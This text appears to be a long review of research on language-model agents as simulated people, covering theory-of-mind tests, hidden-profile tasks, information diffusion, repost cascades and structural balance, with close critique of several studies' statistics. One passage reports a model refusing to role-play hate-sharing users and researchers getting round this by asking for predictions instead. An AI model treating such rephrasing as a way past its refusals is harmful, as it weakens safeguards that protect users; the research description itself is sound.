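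People have a curse of knowledge too, but it affects how they judge what others know. They can't repeat a remark they didn't hear, so the human rate for Zhang's leak is zero. In an experiment by Birch and Bloom (2007), adults estimated where a character would look for an object that had moved while she was away. Those who knew its true location overestimated the chance that she would look there. A study in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave the same task to OpenAI models. GPT-5 got it almost perfectly right with no such bias, while GPT-4o's bias ran in the opposite direction to the human one. An agent standing in for a person should misjudge what others know in the way people do, but never use facts it couldn't have learned. GPT-5 fails the first requirement because it judges what others know too accurately.

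Tracking several people at once is harder. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) describes FANToM as a test of whether a model can follow the beliefs of several characters when some of them missed part of a conversation. Models did worse than people on it in 2023, according to YS and colleagues. In *AffToM* (2026), which tests understanding of feelings rather than facts, GPT-5.5 got only 52% right when it had to follow how several people in a video felt about each other's feelings.

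### Asking for what one does not know

Once the leaks are closed, agents have to get information from each other, and even newer models perform worse when they do. *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve* (Hsu and Lu, 2026) used Concordia to run 18 customer-service tasks in different arrangements. In one, a single assistant with known abilities held all the company's information and tools. In another, six specialists each held some of them and didn't announce who had what.

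All four models Hsu and Lu tested, from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded less often with the specialists than with the single assistant, and the drop was statistically clear for two of them. GPT-5.6 Sol did best with the specialists, at 65%, which was 11 points lower than with the single assistant. That difference could be chance. The setup was harder to work in than most offices because specialists who couldn't help never suggested a colleague who could. Hsu and Lu also can't tell whether failures came from bad questions or from bad answers by the simulated specialists.

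*SOTOPIA-TOM* tests how agents handle private information in 160 workplace scenarios, each with three to five agents. In one, a manager, a personnel officer and a finance officer plan layoffs, and the personnel officer must not reveal that an employee is on protected leave. A language-model judge scores whether the agents share what they should, ask the right colleague for what they lack, do both quickly and keep their secrets. The overall score combines these four measures so that a very bad result on any one lowers it sharply.

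GPT-5 scored highest of the six models, at 0.62 out of 1. Every model scored lowest on asking for what it needed, with scores from 0.13 to 0.32. In 80% of the cases where an agent failed to ask properly for something it needed, it had never asked at all. Conversations lasted about 18 rounds, but most of the useful exchange happened by the fourth.

Making agents keep a running record of what the others knew and wanted raised GPT-4o's overall score from 0.15 to 0.40. An equally long record of the agent's own plans raised it only to 0.33, so the gain came partly from thinking about the others, not just from taking notes.

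Forty years of experiments on human groups suggest that turning a broad goal into a well-aimed question often doesn't come naturally in human teamwork, contrary to what YS and colleagues remark.

### Hidden profiles

In a hidden-profile task, a group must choose between options. Everyone receives shared facts that favour a wrong answer, and each member also holds private facts that would reveal the right one if the group pooled them. Stasser and Titus introduced the method in 1985.

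*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) gives an example in which four agents choose where to evacuate. All four know that West City, across a bridge, has hotels with supplies, and that East Town, through a tunnel, has shelter and volunteers. They know that North Hill has only a school without privacy, and that there is a mudslide on its walking trails. The first agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and the second that a dam upstream is about to release water. The third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth that a huge fire has blocked the truck.

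None of these facts rules out much by itself. Together, the first two rule out the bridge and the last two rule out the tunnel, which leaves the driveway up North Hill. But nobody has told the agents that their information differs, so the second agent has no particular reason to mention the dam.

Li and colleagues gave three such tasks to groups of people and groups of GPT-4.1 agents.

| Correct choices | Before discussion | After discussion | With all facts from the start |
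|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 agents | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

Discussion closed 54% of the gap between the first and last columns for people and 31% for the agents. The agents were better than people at solving the problem when they had all the facts, but worse at getting the facts out of each other.

On the full benchmark of 65 tasks, 15 models averaged 30.1% after discussion, compared with 80.7% for a single agent that had all the facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, at 67.1%. Neither a model's size nor how well it solved the problems on its own reliably predicted how well its group did, and the GPT-5 versions were hardly better than the small GPT-4.1 Mini. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and most of the tasks have no human results.

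The agents failed mainly because they didn't bring up what they knew. On 18 of the tasks, GPT-4.1 groups chose correctly 3.7% of the time. When the program made every agent state all its facts in the first round, they chose correctly 92.6% of the time. A milder rule, which had each agent share one or two relevant facts and give a reason why the leading option might be wrong, brought the score to 80%. Merely telling agents to share everything worked less well, raising the score on the three original tasks from 23.3% to 46.7%. Longer discussions didn't help, and 20 rounds gave a worse result than 15.

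Human groups fail in partly similar ways. According to *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), people mention shared facts more often than private ones and favour facts that support the option they already like. A 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod, summarised in *Consilience* (2026), found that groups spend much more time on common information than on unique information and solve hidden-profile tasks significantly less often than groups with all the facts. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), 138 three-person groups had to agree on whom to hire. Without help, 32.6% agreed on the right candidate, compared with 56.5% when a language model guided the discussion. The model had not been given the candidates' ratings or the answer.

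### Better at the task, or more like people?

Many of these benchmarks treat a higher score as progress, which is right for an AI system that has to get work done. An agent standing in for a person should instead match human scores, so it can score too high. In a further test, groups of Gemini 2.5 Flash agents chose correctly 88.9% of the time on three tasks, apparently the same three that people had solved 38.5% of the time. GPT-5 Mini groups scored 0%. That is a little closer to the human figure, but neither model's groups would be a sensible stand-in for a committee.

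Matching the human score isn't enough either. When Li and colleagues told GPT-4.1 agents that their information might differ, the score rose to 36.7%, almost the same as the human result. But the match depends on a hint that people don't get in the standard task. A better test would compare the discussions. If agents resemble people, they should mention a fact less often when only one of them holds it, and they should withhold facts that count against their first choice. The weaker models' failures look different, at least in the examples that Li and colleagues give, where agents agree on East Town before anyone has objected.

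Simulated people also tend to reveal too much outside the laboratory. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared simulated customers with real ones as test users for AI service agents. The agents succeeded 63.6% of the time with real customers and up to 77.8% with simulated ones, who gave all relevant details upfront and never got really annoyed. Only 1% of messages from customers played by GPT-4o were short, compared with 29% of those from people.

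Omniscient scripts have a similar fault, even with newer models. In *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors*, Kamoi, Godbole and colleagues (2026) had a single model continue each of 300 real meetings and debates for 30 turns, writing every speaker's lines. GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4 all produced far fewer behaviours such as misunderstandings, interruptions and evasive answers than the real speakers had. A writer who knows what everyone means has little reason to write a misunderstanding. When the prompt listed these behaviours and asked for them at the rate seen earlier in the conversation, the models produced too many. Fine-tuning on real conversations made the models repeat themselves.

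## How information spreads between agents

By the end of Smallville's two days, 13 of its 25 residents had heard about the party. That count measures diffusion, the spread of information through a population, but not who kept quiet or how the news changed as it spread. Zhang, Wu and colleagues tried to capture more of this in *Understanding Dynamic Diffusion Process of LLM-based Agents under Information Asymmetry* (2025). Their agents have private knowledge and relationships that can change, and they can bring in outsiders. These features are most of what is needed to simulate the office rumour.

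### Five people and a piece of news

The simulation uses five residents of Smallville: a digital artist, a philosopher, a bar owner, a literature student and a poet whose profile describes him as "loud, rude, toxic". GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, makes their decisions. The agents see each other's profiles but not each other's relationships, actions or memories. Zhang and colleagues arrange the ties as a wheel, where one agent is connected to the other four, or as a circle, where each agent is connected to two neighbours. The ties start out either all positive or all negative.

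The news is one of four texts of about 50 words each:

- Gossip about Sophia, a musician outside the group who has fallen out with her band.
- A policy to raise taxes on high earners and fund schools and healthcare.
- A legal case about a vanished digital artwork, which places some of the five agents near the scene.
- An offer of up to $50,000 for projects that combine art and technology.

The program sends the text to all five agents in the first round, to one agent only, or to one more agent each round until all five have it. Four texts and three ways of releasing them make 12 environments. Two networks and two sets of starting ties bring the total to 48 conditions, and Zhang and colleagues ran each three times.

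A run lasts ten rounds. In each round, an agent can send a message, change a relationship, do both or do nothing. It can write to anyone in the simulation, or invent a new person by choosing an age, gender, temperament, job and relationship. For example, an agent can create a police officer to talk to.

Any agent can write to any other, so the wheel and circle networks matter less than their names suggest. The hub of a wheel normally controls what the other agents hear, but here they can bypass the hub. Agents recruited the same number of newcomers in both networks, as one would expect if the network had little effect.

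### When an agent counts as informed

Zhang and colleagues use three measures of how news spreads. The information gap is the percentage of agents who know the original news, so despite its name, a higher value means more agents are informed. The diffusion gap is the percentage who have passed the news on. Retention is the number of rounds the original news keeps circulating.

In the office rumour, Marta, Ivo, Lena and Ruth know about the job application by Thursday and Omar doesn't, so the information gap is 80%. Marta, Ivo and Lena have told someone but Ruth hasn't, so the diffusion gap is 60%. If Lena now befriends two new colleagues and tells them nothing, the information gap drops to 57% even though nobody has forgotten anything, because four of seven people know.

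The program decides whether an agent knows the news by comparing embeddings of each message and the original text. If the similarity exceeds 80%, it counts the sender as having shared the news and the receiver as knowing it. But agents have instructions in their prompt to change a message as needed for their social purposes. A message such as "There's $50,000 going for art projects, apply next month" could miss the threshold even though it passes on everything useful. The program could also count an agent as sharing the news if it copies out the whole notice and adds that it is a hoax.

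In an earlier experiment, a threshold of this kind disagreed with human judges. In *Exploring Prosocial Irrationality for LLM Agents* (2024), chains of agents retold short stories, and a story counted as distorted if its similarity to the original fell below 0.74. For GPT-3.5, 76% of the retellings fell below the threshold, but human judges marked only 45.5% as distorted. For GPT-4, none fell below it, but human judges marked 9.5% as distorted. That experiment used different software to measure similarity, so the errors in Zhang and colleagues' simulation may be smaller or larger. Zhang and colleagues report no comparison with human judges.

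### Which message gets attention

In a first version, each agent kept every message it had ever received. Over 24 trial runs, the agents mostly repeated themselves, with an average similarity of 0.80 between one action and the next. Zhang and colleagues thought this unlike people, and wrote a "dynamic attention" algorithm that gives each incoming message a weight. It works in four steps:

1. A message gains a point if the receiver has a positive or negative tie to the sender. It gains nothing if the tie is neutral, and loses a point if the sender is a stranger.
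2. The most complex message of the round gains a point, and all others lose one.
3. If the sender has written before, the program checks whether the new message makes that sender's messages more complex as a whole, and adjusts the weight accordingly.
4. Messages from the agent's most frequent contact gain a point, and all others lose one.

The measure of complexity is entropy, which is higher when a text spreads its content over more different elements:

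$$H(X) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i+\epsilon)\log(p_i+\epsilon), \qquad \epsilon = 10^{-9}$$

The tiny $\epsilon$ only prevents the program from taking the logarithm of zero. $p_i$ most naturally means word $i$'s share of the message. In a message of $n$ different words, each share is $1/n$ and the entropy is about $\log n$. Length and varied vocabulary therefore raise the score, and Zhang and colleagues treat both as signs of novelty. Because "Marta is leaving" has only three words, it scores $\log 3 \approx 1.10$, which is lower than almost any remark about football.

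Suppose Ivo gets two messages. Lena, a friend and the person he writes to most, repeats word for word what she told him last round: "The canteen closes early on Friday." A stranger writes: "The building has been sold and we must all leave by June." Lena's six different words give an entropy of 1.79, and the stranger's twelve give 2.48. If the third step is also worth one point up or down, the weights are:

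| Step | Lena's old message | The stranger's news |
|---|---|---|
| Tie to the sender | +1 | −1 |
| Most complex message of the round | −1 | +1 |
| Added complexity | −1 | does not apply |
| Most frequent contact | +1 | −1 |
| Total | 0 | −1 |

Lena's message about the canteen scores highest. Once Ivo has a favourite contact, a stranger can score at most −1, and a friend who is that favourite scores at least 0. An enemy who is the favourite scores just as high as a friend would, because the first step treats hostile and friendly ties alike. Ivo's prompt then lists the weights, with an instruction to pay attention to the larger ones.

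With the algorithm, the average similarity between successive actions fell from 0.80 to 0.57, so the agents became less repetitive. Zhang and colleagues give no comparable figure for people, so we can't tell whether 0.57 is closer to human behaviour than 0.80 or too low.

One of the main findings Zhang and colleagues report is an "information cocoon", in which an agent hears only similar messages. In one run, a recruited agent received ten messages with an average similarity of 0.82. But the same algorithm favours known contacts and gives a contact's messages more weight the more often the agent writes to that contact. This could easily produce small circles that keep exchanging the same news, whatever the language model would have done by itself.

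The algorithm may not be the only cause. The recruit's inbox depended on what other agents chose to send, and agents without the algorithm repeated themselves even more. Comparing inboxes with and without the algorithm would show how much it contributes. Another agent in the same run received 23 messages with an average similarity of 0.41, so the cocoon did not affect every agent.

### What 304 recruits can show

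Zhang and colleagues counted 304 recruits in 48 simulations, though 48 conditions with three runs each would make 144 simulations. They conclude that agents recruit more when relationships are negative, because about 164 recruits (54%) came from runs that started with negative ties and 140 (46%) from runs that started with positive ones. This is very weak evidence, since a fair coin tossed 304 times would give a split at least this uneven nearly one time in five.

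How the news arrived may have mattered more. When only one agent received it, agents created 42% of all recruits, compared with 28% when everyone heard at once and 30% when the news came out gradually. Differences this large would arise by chance only about once in 200 times if recruits were independent, but recruits in the same run are not, since an agent that has invented one friend may well invent another. Judging the result properly would require the counts for each run.

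Agents also seemed to tell newcomers mainly about the funding offer. Of the recruits who received a message close enough to the original news, 87.5% heard about the funding, 12.5% heard about the tax policy, and none heard the gossip or the legal case. These percentages could come from as few as eight recruits, since 12.5% is one eighth.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that agents spread what is relevant to them, but they tested only one text for each kind of content, so relevance is hard to separate from wording. The funding notice mentions digital art, literature and poetry and urges everyone to apply, which strongly encourages the agents to discuss it. The gossip concerns a musician nobody in the group knows.

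Retention was consistently higher when all five agents heard relevant news at once, which contradicts Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that releasing information slowly increases retention. Fewer agents passed the news on when it was released gradually, partly because they had fewer turns in which to share it. The fifth agent heard nothing until round five, so the five agents had 40 turns in total instead of 50.

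Zhang and colleagues connect each result to a theory about people. They link timing to agenda-setting theory, the preference for relevant news to social identity theory, and an agent's repeated creation of contacts to social capital, the resources people get from their networks. But real contacts are scarce, as they admit, and people can't create new friends by writing profiles for them, as the agent does. More importantly, they compare the simulation only with theories, not with data on real groups receiving such news, so their conclusion that agents process information as people do goes well beyond the evidence.

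### Fake news with and without a hint

A rule outside the conversation may have shaped the result of Zhang and colleagues' simulation, and a sentence in the prompt can also shape a result. *From Skepticism to Acceptance* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) simulated agents who discuss a false story with randomly chosen others each day, summarise what they have heard and decide whether to believe it. By the end, every agent believed a political story, but only 43% believed one about science.

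Liu and colleagues say their results agree with the real world, on two grounds. One is earlier research on real social media, in which false political news also spread faster than other kinds. The other is a standard model of epidemics that also fits the simulated curves:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \beta S I - \gamma I$$

Here $I$ is the number of believers and $S$ is the number of non-believers. The parameter $\beta$ controls how quickly belief spreads, and $\gamma$ controls how quickly believers change their minds. Liu and colleagues chose both parameters to fit the simulation, and many other curves that rise and level off would also fit. The match shows that one model resembles another, but it is not evidence about people.

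*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), an audit of published simulations, repeats this experiment. According to the audit, the original prompt told agents that humans often show confirmation bias and instructed the agents to do the same by favouring information that fits their existing beliefs. The version of the prompt in the main text of Liu and colleagues' paper omits this instruction, so many readers would not have known about it.

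The repetition used 30 agents, again played by GPT-3.5, two of whom believed the story at the start. Over 20 rounds, each agent talked to three others per round. An average of 56.1% of agents believed the story at the end with the instruction, compared with 32.8% without it. There were six stories with three runs each, and the results varied a lot. The reported test statistic and p-value, $t(17)=4.35$ and $P=0.011$, are inconsistent, since that statistic would give a p-value of about 0.0004. The reported p-value fits an unpaired test, while the statistic fits a paired one. The drop is unlikely to be chance under either test, although six stories are not many. Rewording the prompts still left a gap of 16 percentage points.

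Agents given the confirmation-bias instruction repeated it word for word in their reasoning and endorsed the fake news. This is strange because 28 of the 30 agents did not believe the story at the start, so one might expect confirmation bias to protect them from it. They may have found that the story suited their other beliefs, or they may have taken the mention of a human weakness as a cue to be gullible, in which case the instruction didn't produce the bias it described.

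Without the instruction, agents often asked for independent verification. In nearly all runs with a false scientific claim, such as one about hurricanes at the equator, every agent rejected it within five rounds. Similarly, agents in *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-Based Agents* (Chuang et al., 2024) moved towards the scientific consensus, and their opinions fragmented only when the prompt gave them confirmation bias. Real people disagree about climate change without being told to, so agents like these are poor stand-ins for them on such questions, with or without the instruction.

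According to the audit, the original result is an artefact of the prompt, which seems right about the size of the effect. But the audit doesn't show that 32.8% is the correct figure. No real group of 30 people discussed these stories, so neither the original figure nor the new one can be compared with human behaviour.

### The telephone game

*Exploring Prosocial Irrationality for LLM Agents* describes a version of the telephone game in which 15 language-model agents pass a rumour from one to the next. For comparison with people, the paper relies on earlier literature, which describes rumours becoming distorted and shorter as they spread. The agents also distorted the rumour, GPT-3.5 far more than GPT-4, but they made it longer.

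The game's prompt included an instruction to pass the message on "as accurately as possible". The PIMMUR audit repeated the game with GPT-3.5, using 20 texts and five chains for each. Without that instruction, similarity in meaning to the original message fell by about 0.011 more per handover, on a scale where 1 means identical, or roughly 0.16 more over 15 handovers.

They also told some agents to be as inaccurate as possible. The result did not differ significantly from the version without an instruction ($P=0.079$), which the audit presents as a sign of how strongly agents distort messages by default. But a p-value just above the usual limit of 0.05 is weak evidence that two conditions are the same. The audit also lists message decay among the effects that vanish or reverse under its rules, but in this experiment decay became stronger and messages lost some of their accuracy.

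Whether the instruction was a mistake depends on what the simulation is supposed to represent. If it represents an experiment whose human participants also had to repeat the message accurately, the agents should receive the same instruction, and removing it would make the comparison worse. If it represents office gossip, the agents should not receive the instruction, because nobody asks Lena to be accurate. In that case, the bigger problem is probably that the agents pad messages that people would shorten.

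### Tests against real cascades

Diffusion is one of the easier things to check, because social media platforms record who shared what and when. These records can be used to reconstruct a cascade, the tree of reposts that grows from one post. Yang and colleagues measure a cascade's scale (the number of users who take part), depth (the longest chain of reposts) and maximum breadth (the most users at any one level of the tree). They attribute the short chains in OASIS partly to its simplified recommendation system. They also note that averages can hide errors, since a cascade that is too large can cancel out one that is too small.

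Huang (2026), in *Simulating Hate Speech Cascades with Multi-LLM Agents*, shows why depth matters. He compared three hateful posts on Bluesky, a social network similar to Twitter, with an entertainment post:

| | Three hateful posts | Entertainment post |
|---|---|---|
| Users in the cascade | 2,241 to 2,929 | 3,919 |
| Longest chain | 4 to 6 | 40 |
| Reposts directly from the original | 84% to 93% | 26% |
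| Average distance between two users | 2.2 to 2.5 | 14.8 |

A simulator that always produces shallow trees would match the hateful posts well but the other post badly. The tree shapes are partly inferred, because Bluesky's records do not show where a user saw a post. Huang assigned each repost to the most recent earlier reposter whom the user follows, or to the original post if there was none. A repost by someone who found the post through a recommendation therefore counts as a direct repost. Three more hateful posts that Huang examined had much deeper cascades, with chains of 24 to 38, and drew many critical replies.

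In Huang's simulation, GPT-4o mini estimates how likely each user is to repost a text, given the text, the user's profile and the user's neighbours. In a pilot that asked the model to play the user directly, it often refused to play someone who shares hate, so the harmless post reached 92% of users and the hateful ones at most 5%. Asking the model to predict what the user would do largely avoided the refusals.

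The results are mixed. The agents' error on the average distance between users was 0.73, compared with about 1.06 for simple rules and 0.57 for a single language model without individual profiles. The agents did worse than a one-line rule at reproducing how much people with a similar history of engaging with toxic posts tend to repost from each other. The rule, which used this history directly, had an error of 0.014, and the agents had one of 0.079. The agents' main advantage was that they could read the posts and respond differently to hateful and harmless ones, which the simple rules cannot do.

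No method could reproduce the size of the real cascades. Even if each user reposted whenever someone they followed did, the hateful cascades would reach only 8% to 24% of their real size, because most of the reposters were not connected to each other. Most of these users had found the post through some route other than the ties in the simulation.

*MIDSim* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) adds recommendations and searches to the posts agents see from accounts they follow. The researchers tested it on discussions on Weibo, RedNote and Twitter about a leak of reviewers' names at an AI conference in November 2025. The simulated number of reposts and comments was off by 2% to 7%, depending on the platform. On Twitter, the best older model was off by 22%. When agents had only one kind of feed, the simulation was more accurate with followed accounts on Weibo and with recommendations on RedNote and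 Twitter.

Those figures cover only one event and only its total volume. The researchers also set the chance of seeing followed accounts' posts to 100% on two platforms and 5.5% on Twitter. Using such different settings can bring the simulated totals much closer to the real ones. In an example from RedNote, the simulated comments were mostly supportive or neutral and left out some of the opposing views in the real discussion. A simulation can therefore produce the right number of comments without reproducing the disagreement among them.

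A more basic weakness of both studies is that neither tests whether a simulation can predict who will respond to a post. Huang's agents represent real people who reposted the post, and those in *MIDSim* represent real people who took part in the discussion, but most users who see a post scroll past it. *Integrating LLM and Diffusion-Based Agents for Social Simulation* (2025) warns that large simulations may be poor at predicting which users will spread something, especially users with little recorded activity, even if the overall trend looks realistic.

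Some simulated cascades are not meant to represent people. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026), 1,000 agents without memory, prompted to maximise engagement, decide whether to share a post. The size of the cascade depends on both the network and the post. This setup is reasonable for studying AI accounts built to attract attention, but it would be a poor starting point for modelling people, because many people share a post just to show it to a friend.

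## How relationships are represented and change

A program can simulate a cascade of reposts with little more than a list of who follows whom. To simulate the office rumour, it also has to represent Marta's trust in Ivo and Ivo's dislike of Omar, and change Marta's trust once Ruth congratulates her in the corridor. Researchers store these relationships in four main ways.

### Four ways to store a tie

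| Form | How it changes | Who can see it | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label, such as positive, negative or general | The agent picks a new label | Usually only the agent that holds it | Strength, mixed feelings and the reason |
| Score, such as −5 to 5 | A rule adds or subtracts points, or the model names a new number | Any agent whose prompt includes it | The reason |
| Sentences in memory | The agent adds impressions after each meeting | Only that agent, and only when the program retrieves them | Easy comparison between ties |
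| Edge in a network | The program adds or removes a link | The program, and sometimes other agents | Usually everything except that the tie exists |

Zhang and colleagues use private labels to represent the ties between their agents. In a system like theirs, one agent's label for another can change from positive to negative overnight, but the new label will look the same as its label for someone who once caused it a minor inconvenience.

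A score can distinguish those two, but someone has to decide how many points a betrayal takes away. In the office example, Marta's tie to Ivo fell from 4 to −1. If every friendly lunch afterwards adds one point, the friendship recovers in five lunches. If a lunch adds 0.2, it takes 25. The researcher's rule therefore determines in advance how long the quarrel lasts. Asking the language model for a new score avoids the rule, but a 3 from Marta may not mean the same as a 3 from Omar.

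Describing a relationship in sentences preserves the reasons for an agent's feelings. But in Smallville, an agent's feelings about a neighbour depended on which memories the program retrieved, so a grudge could be missing from one conversation and back in the next. Friendly and hostile ties are also hard to count when they are described in sentences. *The PIMMUR Principles* classifies them with VADER, a tool that scores text largely by its positive and negative words. VADER would probably score "Ivo was kind, funny and generous until he told everyone my secret" as positive.

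Edges suit large populations, where an agent either follows another or doesn't. A researcher can also combine the forms, for example by keeping a score for the program to use and a sentence that explains it.

### Ties and news change each other

People share news with their friends and become friendlier toward those who share news with them. For example, Lena tells Ivo the office news because she likes him, and he likes her a little more for it. Omar hears nothing, so he has nothing to pass on, and his colleagues learn little by having lunch with him. After a few weeks, Ivo may be much better informed and better liked than Omar, even if their colleagues liked them almost equally at the start.

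This loop works properly only if each tie changes in response to what its owner knows. Suppose the program's log records on Monday that Ivo told Lena the secret, and the program lowers Marta's tie to Ivo at once. The lower score leaks Ivo's disclosure into Marta's prompt, which on Tuesday will include her distrust of him, two days before she has any reason for it. Li and Tao's general scheme makes this mistake easy because its transition rule updates the network from all the agents' actions together, including those that Marta never saw. A safer program would wait until Thursday, when Ruth's congratulations enter Marta's memory, and then let the model decide whom she blames.

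Marta may be wrong to blame Ivo. If Lena had overheard the secret in the canteen and Ivo had told nobody, Marta would have the same memory and be just as angry. If the program used its log to correct her, it would spare Ivo, but it would also remove a kind of mistake that damages real friendships.

Zhang and colleagues avoid the leak by having each agent change its own labels, but agents with a full record of past messages rarely changed their ties. Adding an attention algorithm made the agents' actions less repetitive, but the comparison measures repetition, not how many ties changed.

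### Balanced and unbalanced triangles

Ties can also affect each other. Structural balance theory, which Fritz Heider introduced in 1946, describes how this happens within a triad, a group of three. According to Heider's rules, a friend of a friend or an enemy of an enemy is a friend, and a friend of an enemy or an enemy of a friend is an enemy. If Marta likes Ivo and Lena but they dislike each other, she should feel some pressure to reconcile them or drop one of them. In 1967 James Davis relaxed the theory to allow three people who are all enemies, which lets a population split into more than two hostile camps.

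Three ties with two possible signs give eight patterns:

| Marta and Ivo | Marta and Lena | Ivo and Lena | Balanced for Heider | Balanced for Davis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | + | yes | yes |
| + | + | − | no | no |
| + | − | + | no | no |
| − | + | + | no | no |
| + | − | − | yes | yes |
| − | + | − | yes | yes |
| − | − | + | yes | yes |
| − | − | − | no | yes |

Under Heider's definition, a triad is balanced if the product of its three signs is positive. If each sign were set by a coin toss, a triad would have a 50% chance of being balanced under Heider's definition (4 of the 8 possible patterns) and a 62.5% chance under Davis's (5 of 8).

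These shares fall sharply if ties have a direction and a balanced triad must also be mutual. Marta can like Ivo while he dislikes her, so three people have six feelings about each other and $2^6 = 64$ possible patterns. Only 4 of the 64 (6.25%) are then balanced under Heider's definition and 5 (7.8%) under Davis's. A result of 60% under Davis's definition could therefore be slightly below chance or nearly eight times chance, depending on how the researcher coded the ties.

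### Three models in a triangle

In *Large Language Models can Achieve Social Balance*, Cisneros-Velarde (2024) tested whether groups of three agents move towards balance. The agents had no personas or memory. Each prompt described the current ties in words and asked whether the agent's new tie to another individual would be positive or negative. All three agents updated their ties at the same time, for ten rounds, and each of the 64 starting patterns was run ten times. A triad counted as balanced only if its ties were mutual, so 7.8% of triads would be balanced by chance.

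The prompt called the tie a "relationship", an "appraisal" or an "opinion". It also came in two versions. Suppose Marta is reconsidering how she feels about Ivo. Both versions include her current feeling about him and his feeling about Lena. The version that Cisneros-Velarde calls homophily adds Marta's feeling about Lena. The influence version, as printed, adds Lena's feeling about Marta. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended in balance, with homophily before the slash and influence after it.

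| | Relationship | Appraisal | Opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 76.6 / 87.5 | 100 / 54.7 | 18.8 / 26.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.6 / 25.6 | 44.2 / 0 | 98.4 / 56.3 |
| Mistral 7B | refused / 9.4 | 23.4 / 7.8 | 10.9 / 7.8 |

Most of the Llama figures are far above 7.8%, while most of Mistral's are close to it. In two settings, Mistral's figures equal the share of starting patterns that were already balanced, so ten rounds of updates produced no net increase in balance.

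Agents that simply apply Heider's rules provide a stricter comparison. In the homophily version, an agent likes another person if the two of them agree about the third, and dislikes that person otherwise. If every agent follows this rule, all 64 starting patterns reach balance within two rounds and stay there. Llama 3 70B matched this result when the prompt said "appraisal", but reached balance only 18.8% of the time when it said "opinion". Such a large difference from changing one word makes it hard to believe that the model has a settled understanding of friendship.

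Agents that apply the rules would also end up as three friends in only a quarter of cases, because Heider's four balanced patterns are equally likely. With the two Llama models, the balanced triads were overwhelmingly made up of three friends, while Mistral produced the most triads of three enemies. So a Llama agent may reach balance mainly by liking everyone. Cisneros-Velarde suggests that safety training made the Llama models more positive. That is plausible, but Mistral comes from another developer and differs in many other ways that could also explain the result.

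The models ran at temperature zero, where a model nearly always gives the same answer to the same prompt, so the ten runs from each starting pattern are nearly identical. The 640 runs behind each percentage therefore amount to only about 64 distinct cases.

In larger groups the results reversed. Ten agents form 120 triads, and all of them must be balanced for the group to count as balanced, which would almost never happen by chance. With "relationship" and homophily, Llama 3 8B achieved this in all ten runs and the larger Llama in none. But these groups were balanced only in Davis's sense, which counts a group as balanced even if everybody hates everybody, and the models leaned more towards hostility in larger groups.

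Cisneros-Velarde's experiment tested how language models handle friendly and hostile ties, and it shows that different models handle them differently. It provides little evidence about people, because it compares the models with a theory rather than with measured friendships. The theory was also probably in the models' training data. In the setting where Llama 3 70B always reached balance, about 14% of its replies mentioned "dissonance", the psychologists' term for the discomfort that is supposed to drive people towards balance.

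### When agents have to work out who likes whom

Real people are rarely given a list of who likes whom, so *The PIMMUR Principles* repeated the opinion experiment with Llama 3 70B and three changes. Each agent got a name and a personality. Each agent described its feelings in its own words, and VADER scored the description as positive or negative. The prompt no longer stated how the other two felt about each other, so the agent had to infer this from a group conversation.

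The share of balanced runs fell from 60.7% with the original design to 34.4%. Even if only the 64 starting patterns count as independent cases, a drop this large would happen by chance less than 0.5% of the time.

The audit also tested each change separately. Removing the cues to the theory had the largest effect, while letting agents describe their feelings in free text had almost none by itself. The small effect of free text suggests that VADER's scoring errors did not cause the drop, although opinions formed in a long conversation may be harder to score than replies to a direct question.

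The result for the theory cues is harder to interpret. The audit removed them by replacing the statements about who likes whom with conversation. This took away both the hint that the agents were in a balance experiment and the facts they needed to balance their relationships. Marta can't take Ivo's side against Lena if she doesn't know that they have fallen out. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could keep the facts but make the theory less obvious, perhaps by telling Marta that Ivo rolls his eyes whenever Lena's name comes up. They could also ask each agent how it thinks the others feel about each other, and check whether those that guess correctly move towards balance.

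Whether 34.4% is high or low depends on how the audit coded its 64 directed patterns. If it also required mutual feelings, as Cisneros-Velarde did, chance would produce balance 7.8% of the time, and the agents reached it more than four times as often. If it reduced each pair to a single sign, chance would produce balance 62.5% of the time. In that case, the original design did no better than chance, and the new one did much worse.

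The directed starting patterns support the lower figure, but the audit's result for the original design, 60.7%, is far above the 18.8% that Cisneros-Velarde got with what looks like the same model, wording and information. A looser way of counting, a different temperature setting or a different copy of the model could explain the gap. Until someone explains it, the fall from 60.7% to 34.4% is good evidence that the design matters, but it doesn't reliably show how balanced these agents are.

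Friendliness alone could also produce either number. If agents ignore each other's ties and answer positively 92% of the time, all six feelings among three agents will be positive in $0.92^6$, or about 61%, of runs. If they answer positively 84% of the time, the share is about 35%. Researchers should therefore report which balanced patterns the agents reached, because a group of three friends is weak evidence that the agents reasoned about friends and enemies.

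The audit found agents who stayed friends with two others who disliked each other. Heider's balance theory treats this as unstable, but many people keep such friendships for years. Fewer balanced triads might make the agents more or less like people, and only data on real triads could show which.

### How some agents become popular

The audit's rerun of a network-growth experiment gave a less dramatic result. In a 2023 study by De Marzo, Pietronero and Garcia, agents join a network one at a time, and each newcomer chooses friends from a list showing how many friends every member already has. The set-up resembles Barabási and Albert's model, in which newcomers prefer members in proportion to their number of friends, so a few members end up with a huge number of friends. *The PIMMUR Principles* objects that people don't normally see such counts, and that when members differ only in name and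 number of friends, newcomers may choose by name.

In the rerun, no agent sees the counts. The prompt describes a dinner reception, where each newcomer has a short conversation with every existing member, writes one sentence about each, and chooses up to three as friends. One run with 300 agents needs 44,850 conversations, so the audit did not repeat the original's 2,500 agents.

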